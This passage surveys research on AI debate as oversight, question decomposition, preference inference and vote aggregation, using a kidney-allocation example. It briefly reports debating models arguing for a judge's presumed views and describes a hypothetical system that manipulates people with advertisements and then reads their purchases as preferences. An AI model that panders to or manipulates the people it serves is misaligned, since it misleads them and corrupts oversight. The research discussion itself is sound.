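Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested splitting a judgement among several people, using arguments about film reviews. One person read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. Another reader added quotations against it. Each judge, without seeing the review, estimated how likely one step of the argument was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

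Of the 49 claims, 24 were true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of evidence, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. Rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the results, and another reasonable setting gave only 55% accuracy. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

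The trial was exploratory and covered only what a text says, but it showed that people can sometimes catch a false claim without seeing the whole argument.

### Debates about disputed facts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a setup researchers call consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was right half the time.

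*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant saw only one session. The table gives the share of correct judgements in both studies.

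| Questions | Session | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific developments | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific developments | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate seems to help people partly by protecting correct beliefs. Participants with mainstream views about COVID-19 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Some of the larger improvement in the second study may be due to chance, because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give and 10 points below the consultancy group.

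Programs are less dependable judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates in Carro and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. Still, the dependability of programs matters for a hospital that wants to divide a question into thousands of parts, because it could not afford human judges for every part.

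The gap in ability between judge and debater also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. Success fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger, but debate did best at a given gap.

Persuasive style can outweigh the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read debates about detective stories and name the guilty suspect, with a bonus for the right answer. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon, extra length or logical fallacies. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval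 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show which techniques worked. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six language models, so an untested rewrite would probably have less effect, although training a system to win debates would also favour whatever worked.

### Debates about moral questions

The questions about film reviews, COVID-19 claims, scientific developments and detective stories all have right answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used questions without right answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Four language models debated 145 of these questions, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates under instructions to stay objective.

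The judge chose the same side in about 85% of the debates on a given question, no matter which models were arguing. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part, although one side may sometimes have had the better case. When the debaters took turns, the judge also tended to favour whoever spoke second, which is clearly an error because the order of speaking has nothing to do with the morality of an act.

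When the researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with a debating model's usual opinion, the model often chose to defend the judge's likely view instead. A system that knew a committee member had three children might therefore argue for giving weight to dependants because she would be easy to persuade.

No people judged these debates, and without right answers nobody could measure whether debate improved the verdicts. The experiment shows that debates about moral questions can have some of the same faults as debates about facts, but it doesn't show whether they help a person work out what she values.

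Debate may help less with questions about values. Irving and Askell say that debate is useful only when the debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise direct questions are enough. Two systems can easily know more than a committee member about what happens to patients' children, but not about how much the children's loss matters to her. They may still remind her of something she had forgotten.

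### Mistakes that multiply or repeat

Suppose an answer depends on ten sub-answers, all of which must be right. If each is right 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent, all ten will be right about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). To raise that to 95%, each sub-answer would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

Ought's results fit this pattern. Its longer arguments averaged about four steps. If judges had accepted each sound step 81% of the time, they would have accepted about 41% of the true claims, close to the 10 out of 24 they did accept.

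The hospital could ask three people each sub-question and take the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, each sub-answer is then right 99.3% of the time, and all ten are right 93% of the time. The hospital needs thirty answers instead of ten, but the added accuracy may be worth the extra work.

But people often make the same mistakes. Suppose the hospital estimates the chance that a patient's children will go into care by multiplying three figures: the chance that he dies waiting, the chance that no other parent can look after them, and the chance that no relative will. If sympathy leads everyone to overstate each figure by a fifth, the result is 1.2<sup>3</sup> = 1.73 times too high, and asking more people won't correct this systematic bias.

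Language models share more mistakes than one might expect. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, in panels made up of copies of one model, the correlation between errors on one test was 0.66 to 0.71 for one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 for another. At a correlation of 0.7, a panel of any size reduces random variation no more than 1.4 independent judges would. Mixing models from different families did not make their errors independent.

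### Lost context and gaps between the parts

A clerk who sees only the question "Does anybody depend on this patient?" may reasonably answer yes because the patient employs forty people, though that isn't what the committee wanted to know.

In Ought's trial, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Other details in the review made this clear, such as a character who had graduated from college, but they were too scattered to fit into a short quotation. A judge who saw only that step had little chance of judging it correctly.

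A program can also fail to answer the full original question when it combines the parts. *Atom of Thoughts for Markov LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which describes a method of dividing questions for language models, gives the example "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?" The model can ask about each plant separately. But after it merges the parts into a simpler question, the answer may cover only one plant but appear to cover both.

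Sometimes every sub-claim is true but the conclusion still doesn't follow. In another of Ought's examples, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. It was true that he discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, as the sub-claims stated. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap, and the person arguing against the claim couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, which can't show what is missing from a review.

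The committee could make a similar mistake. Even if children suffer when a parent dies waiting, and a transplant would save this parent, favouring parents may not reduce the total harm to dependants. The patient who doesn't get the kidney may be looking after an elderly mother whom the files don't mention.

### Replies and what they assume

Some of these faults are easy to fix. The hospital can print the original question above every sub-question, so that the clerk knows why she is asking about dependants. Ought suggested letting people argue against a claim in their own words, and making each step simpler. Simpler steps mean more steps, though, and so more chances for mistakes to compound.

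Other replies change the rules of debate. The original theory assumed the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation, which might double with every extra step in the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with far less computation. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form a person could judge, which loses much of the saving from following a single line of disagreement.

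*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the "obfuscated arguments problem". Suppose a system in a debate supports a false answer with a hundred claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. An opponent who must pick out the false claim will be right 1% of the time, so the false answer usually wins, even if both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere. Such arguments had arisen by accident in earlier experiments.

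Under the new rules, one system, the prover, still divides its answer into claims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, dividing it further if necessary, until a person can judge what remains.

In the example, the estimator can give every claim a probability of 99%. If the claims are independent and all must be true, the answer has only a 37% chance of being right. The prover can't show that any particular estimate is too low, because it can't identify which claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover this way, using a comparable amount of computing.

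The estimator could use the same tactic against a sound argument. If all hundred claims are true, each estimate of 99% is off by only one point, but together they lower the answer's probability to 37%. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on small changes in the claims' probabilities. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the answer even when it is true.

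An argument is more stable when its parts can replace one another. Suppose an argument has three independent reasons, each with an 80% chance of being sound. It has a 99% chance of succeeding if any one reason is enough, but a 51% chance if it needs all three.

These proofs assume that people answer the final, simplest questions correctly. They also cover only questions where the right answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that people can check using those human judgements. These assumptions may be close enough to the truth for questions about what happens to patients' children. But the question of whether the children's loss should count has no such proof apart from the members' own judgements, which may conflict and change from day to day.

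A close value question is also unstable, since a slight change in how much a member cares about one consideration can reverse her answer. The protocol might then reject both the argument for giving weight to dependants and the argument against it. That would at least show the committee that splitting the question hadn't settled it. The members would still have to decide for themselves, preferably with the factual answers and the original, undivided question in front of them.

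## Combining conflicting answers and checking the result

By the time the members decide, the hospital has many conflicting answers. One member's choices contradict her reasons, the survey contradicts the committee's records, and the members disagree with each other. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides learning a group's values into three stages. Identification finds the values that matter in a particular setting, estimation works out how each person ranks them, and aggregation combines the individual rankings into one for the group. Mistakes in one stage carry into the next. If nobody identified late referral as a concern, the hospital can't estimate how much the nurse cares about it or give it weight in a vote.

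### When a person's choices and reasons disagree

At the estimation stage, the hospital may find that a member's reasons don't fit her choices. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) studied this conflict in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, using a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Participants divided 100 points among six policies, such as letting residents arrange their own energy, and could explain each choice in writing. Of the 1,376 participants, 876 gave at least one explanation. Annotators had marked the values mentioned in each explanation, and the researchers used the five most common, including cost-effectiveness and self-determination.

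In the kidney example, one of their methods would work like this. A member gives 60 points to ranking patients by waiting time and 40 to ranking them by years gained. The hospital assumes that the waiting-time rule serves both fairness and health, since patients get sicker as they wait, and that the other rule serves only health. Each value gets the points of every rule that serves it, so health gets 100 and fairness gets 60. But the member explains only her support for waiting time, writing that nobody should be passed over. Because her explanation doesn't mention health, the method stops counting the waiting-time rule towards it. Health falls to 40, and fairness comes first with 60.

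Liscio and colleagues draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who holds that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. By this logic, if health had influenced a person's choice, she should have mentioned it. This is a strong assumption, because she may have thought health too obvious to write down, and people can argue fluently for choices they never made.

To test the methods, two people who knew the survey read participants' points and explanations, and judged which of two values each participant ranked higher. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, rankings that combined points with explanations matched their judgements 2.64 times as often as rankings from points alone. The points did badly partly because the researchers had marked cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so it came first, or tied for first,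 however people divided their points. Explanations alone did about as well as the combination. Because the judges had read the explanations, the test favoured any method that used them.

Liscio and colleagues would also go back to people whose answers conflict. Their system ranks each person's values twice, once from her points and once from her explanations. It starts with the people whose two rankings differ most and asks them whether a language model interpreted their explanations correctly. A person can correct the model if it misread her; otherwise, she can change her points or add a reason she left out.

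The researchers only simulated this step, using the annotators' stored labels in place of participants' replies. Picking people by the distance between their rankings improved the estimates no faster than picking them at random. One likely cause is that the system tended to pick people who had written little. A short explanation mentions few values and leaves the rest tied, so the resulting ranking looks very different from a full one without contradicting it. A hospital could instead count only the pairs of values that two people rank in opposite orders or, with ten members, ask everyone.

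### When the methods disagree

A member may reconcile her points with her reasons, then act differently at the next meeting and regret it afterwards. In ordinary life, though, what people say they want, what they do and what they regret mostly agree. Armstrong compares this to a town where every day brings either bright sun or a snowstorm. Air pressure, wind, cloud and temperature are different things, but in that town any one of them predicts the others. That would no longer be true if the weather became more varied.

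Armstrong expects powerful AI systems to make the measures of people's values disagree in the same way, by taking people into situations unlike those in which the measures agreed. People would welcome some of these situations, such as a world without absolute poverty, so avoiding them all is not a solution. Suppose the kidney assistant could predict each patient's death to within a week. The committee might say that every patient should wait until the last safe moment, but refuse to make a frightened patient wait, and then regret the refusal when somebody else dies. Past cases can't show which of these responses to follow, because the responses never conflicted before.

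Armstrong argues that choosing between the methods requires a theory of what values are. People have some sense of when each method fails. For example, they don't expect complete honesty from someone testifying in court, and they know that audiences choose to be frightened by films. But nobody has turned this sense into rules that a program could follow, and people don't always agree about when a method has failed.

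One reply is that idealised deliberation could settle the matter. Christiano proposed a procedure in which simulated people in an ideal environment try to work out what human values are. A commenter asked Armstrong how anyone could do better if even these people's answer bore no relation to our real values. Armstrong answered that the procedure could fail in ways we can already describe, such as social pressure within the group. If we can recognise that its answer would be wrong, our values can't just be whatever it produces. The commenter replied that the simulated people could anticipate the same failures and have some of the group examined from outside. Armstrong thinks this would help but doubts the group would notice every problem in time.

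A hospital can use a small version of this idea without settling the argument. It could send hard cases to a panel with more time and better information, and treat the panel's answer as good evidence that might still be wrong.

### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Behaviour alone can't settle a conflict between methods, even though acting on a value usually demands more of a person than talking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what somebody wants. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and even one who knew what she would do in every situation could choose any reward function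 and find a planner that makes it fit.

Suppose a member always gives the kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. At least three explanations fit:

- She wants to save years of life and always succeeds.
- She wants to waste years of life, but always picks the option that serves this goal worst.
- She wants nothing and acts this way regardless.

In the earlier choice model, someone who pursues a goal perfectly can behave exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal and always chooses wrongly. The model multiplies each option's reward by *β*, which measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With rewards of 2.6 for A and 2.4 for B and a *β* of 1, the member chose A 55% of the time. With rewards of −2.6 and −2.4 and a *β* of −1, she would do the same. Observing more of her choices can't show which set of values is correct. The model gives a single answer only because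 its designers assume that *β* is positive.

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner barely lengthens the program, so simplicity can't rule out the perfectly mistaken member. The explanation in which she wants nothing is among the simplest. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last point but don't prove it, and program length also depends on the programming language.

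An assistant that made no assumptions about how people plan couldn't even limit the harm it might do. Whatever it did, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the member's behaviour.

Yet people judge each other's wishes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. Researchers have proposed several that would make it possible to infer preferences from behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) assume that people mostly choose what they want but make random mistakes, as the Bradley–Terry model does. Under this assumption, a habit of choosing whichever file is on top looks like a real preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) model particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and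 estimate them together with the person's preferences, but this method accounts only for the biases included in the model.

Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) study how people can make the best use of limited time and thought, which could explain many apparent mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think inferring people's goals this way would be extremely difficult, and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

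They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Seeing whether she based her decision on her cards or on Bob's manner would reveal which goal she has. With a human Alice, though, somebody would first have to work out what her brain activity represents.

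Asking a person about her goals is easier than inferring them from her behaviour, but her answer is also behaviour, and someone mistaken about everything would describe her own goals wrongly. Liscio and colleagues make a normative assumption when they trust people's explanations. A hospital has to make one too, and it should write the assumption down so that members can object if it misrepresents them.

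### When people disagree

Even if the hospital knew exactly what each member valued, it would still have to combine their views. Suppose patient A would gain 10 more years of life than patient B, but B has waited 4 years longer. Six of the ten members count a year of waiting as worth 1 year of life, and the other four count it as worth 6. A member prefers B if they count a year of waiting as worth more than 2.5 years of life, so the six prefer A and the four prefer B.

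| Way of combining the members | Years of life per year of waiting | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | B |
| Majority vote | Not needed | A |
| Figure that minimises the largest disagreement | 3.5 | B |
| Two separate profiles | 1 and 6 | A under one, B under the other |

Averaging gives the kidney to B, although six members prefer A, and the average is a figure that no member holds. Voting gives the kidney to A, but over a hundred similar cases it would choose the patient like A every time, and the other four members would never get their way.

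Liscio and colleagues treat this as a choice between ethical principles. A utilitarian consensus stays closest to the majority, which here gives 1. An egalitarian consensus minimises the distance to whoever is furthest from it, which gives 3.5. They warn that one false report can greatly change an egalitarian result. If one of the four members whose figure is 6 claims 16 instead, the egalitarian result rises from 3.5 to 8.5, while the average rises only from 3 to 4 and the result of the vote stays the same.

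With three or more patients, the hospital also needs a voting rule. The three members who had different understandings of waiting time ranked the patients C, D, E; D, C, E; and E, D, C. Each patient has one first place, so counting only first places produces a tie. Under the Borda rule, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. D wins with 4 points, against 3 for C and 2 for E. But if the member who favours C falsely puts D last, all three patients tie on 3 points.

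A vote also covers only the options on the ballot. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that adding up individual preferences isn't enough for democratic control of an algorithm. For example, a member who objects to ranking patients at all can't express that objection by ranking C, D and E. A moral graph is built by asking people which values are wiser instead of which option should win.

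The hospital could also keep separate profiles, to avoid a compromise that represents nobody. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people who weigh values similarly and learn one set of weights for each group. They measure representativeness, the average share of comparisons on which a person agrees with her group's profile. On the choice between A and B, the committee's averaged profile scores 40%, because it ranks B above A and only four of the ten members agree. The two separate profiles score 100%. Giving every person a separate profile would also score 100%, so the researchers also measure conciseness, which is low when two profiles rank most options alike.

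Their method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. The committee doesn't meet this condition because its members mean different things by "waiting time". The researchers also tested the method on artificial societies, where such agreement is easy to arrange.

A hospital that keeps separate profiles still needs a way to decide who gets a particular kidney. It could choose a profile by lottery for each case, with a 60% chance of using the majority's. In a hundred cases like this one, patients like A would then receive about 60 kidneys and patients like B about 40.

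### Weights for a kidney exchange

The kidney-exchange study by Freedman and colleagues used one set of weights to represent everyone who took the survey. The weights only broke ties, but in simulations patients of the most popular type received kidneys nearly twice as often as those of the least popular type. The pooled weights also did not reflect disagreement, since a type that most people ranked second lost every tie with the favourite, even though some people preferred the second type.

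Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, replaced the single set of weights with a distribution of weights across people. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the program drew a set of weights at random and used it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Freedman then ranked each recipient's type among the eight types by the weights drawn. The median rank over 50 simulations was 3.24, where 1 is the best possible. It was 3.66 with pooled weights and 4.06 with ties broken at random. All three methods matched about 62% of patients.

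This measure favours the new method, because it scores each match using the same weights that helped choose it. It also doesn't settle whether a patient's chances should depend on a random draw. Patients may feel cheated if they lose because the program drew an unusual opinion, but those whom a fixed rule always puts last may prefer the draw. Freedman notes that the survey participants weren't representative of society and suggests that future work might give more weight to doctors and people in the exchange.

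### Voting on donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried voting with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that takes donated food to places such as food pantries. An algorithm that decides which of hundreds of recipients gets the food has to balance equity against efficiency. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each built a computer model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. Each model ranks the options, and the Borda rule combines the rankings (*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, 2026).

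Many voters compared as many as 100 pairs of options. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the resulting models predicted people's comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants also felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and that the project helped to reveal inconsistencies in the organisation's own decisions, a benefit that a hospital might want.

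### Why more answers don't cure bias

A shared bias stays in the result however the hospital combines the answers, even in a very large survey. Suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 10 and the bias is 3. With 100 answers, the mean squared error of the average is 3² + 10²/100 = 10. With 10,000 answers, it is 3² + 10²/10,000 = 9.01, so collecting a hundred times as many answers reduces the mean squared error by only about a tenth.

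The larger survey may also be more misleading because it looks more precise. A 95% confidence interval around the average of 100 answers would contain the true figure only about 15% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the interval would be a tenth as wide and would almost never contain the true figure.

As with reversed wordings, a second method with a different bias can help much more. If half of the 100 answers come from a method whose bias is −1, the average bias is 1 and the mean squared error falls to 1² + 10²/100 = 2.

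### Checks and what they miss

The hospital can set aside some of a member's choices, fit a model to the rest and test how well it predicts the ones set aside. A score like the 90% for the food-donation models is encouraging, but it depends on how hard the choices are. If four fifths of the pairs are easy and a model gets 99% of those right, it will score 89% overall even if it gets only half of the close pairs right. The hospital should therefore report the score for close pairs separately.

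Accurate predictions also don't show what the member values, because someone who wanted the opposite and was always wrong about how to get it would make the same choices. And a system can make its own predictions come true. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one that shows people manipulative advertisements, then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products.

Asking a member the same questions again shows how accurate a model of her answers could be. If she gives her usual answer to controversial pairs 86% of the time, as people did on average in Boerstler and colleagues' study, a model that always predicted that answer would be right 86% of the time. No model given only the patients' details could do better. A score of 84% on such pairs would leave little to improve, while 65% would suggest that the model had failed to capture some pattern in her answers. Retesting can't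 detect a stable bias, though. If a member always favours the top file and the hospital never changes the order, she will give the same answers every time.

If a member's survey answers, reasons and past decisions all give waiting about the same weight, the result is less likely to come from the wording of one form. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a fault, for example because the same language model wrote the survey and conducted the interviews. If Armstrong's argument is right, the methods may also stop agreeing in unfamiliar cases.

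The hospital can also ask members whether they endorse the values it has attributed to them. The other checks can't replace this one, because only the members can say whether they stand by a value. But people often accept inaccurate descriptions of themselves, and they may approve a set of weights without knowing what it would do. In the simulations by Freedman and colleagues, almost all of the weights' effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those where the patient had type O. A member who approves of favouring younger patients may not expect that result, so the hospital should show her who gains and who loses under her weights before it asks for her approval.

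### Finding the stage that went wrong

When a member rejects the result, the hospital can trace her objection to one of the three stages. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, the system may have misread her behaviour, or it may have combined people's values wrongly. Liscio and colleagues imagine a woman called Amber taking part in a consultation on COVID-19 rules. A program acting for her detects that her estimated values differ from the group's. It can ask her what led her to support a particular proposal and show her which values it found in her arguments. Liscio and colleagues want people to have clear ways to dispute the results, but they leave open how to tell when the results are good enough to use.

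Suppose the nurse who worries about late referrals objects to the final weights. If late referral isn't on the list of values, the hospital has to add it and question everyone again, because the others never had a chance to consider it. If it is on the list but has almost no weight in her profile, the hospital should check how it interpreted her answers. If her profile is right but late referral still has almost no weight in the group's result, asking her more questions won't help. The committee then has to decide whether its way of combining answers is fair to someone who sees patients the other members never meet.
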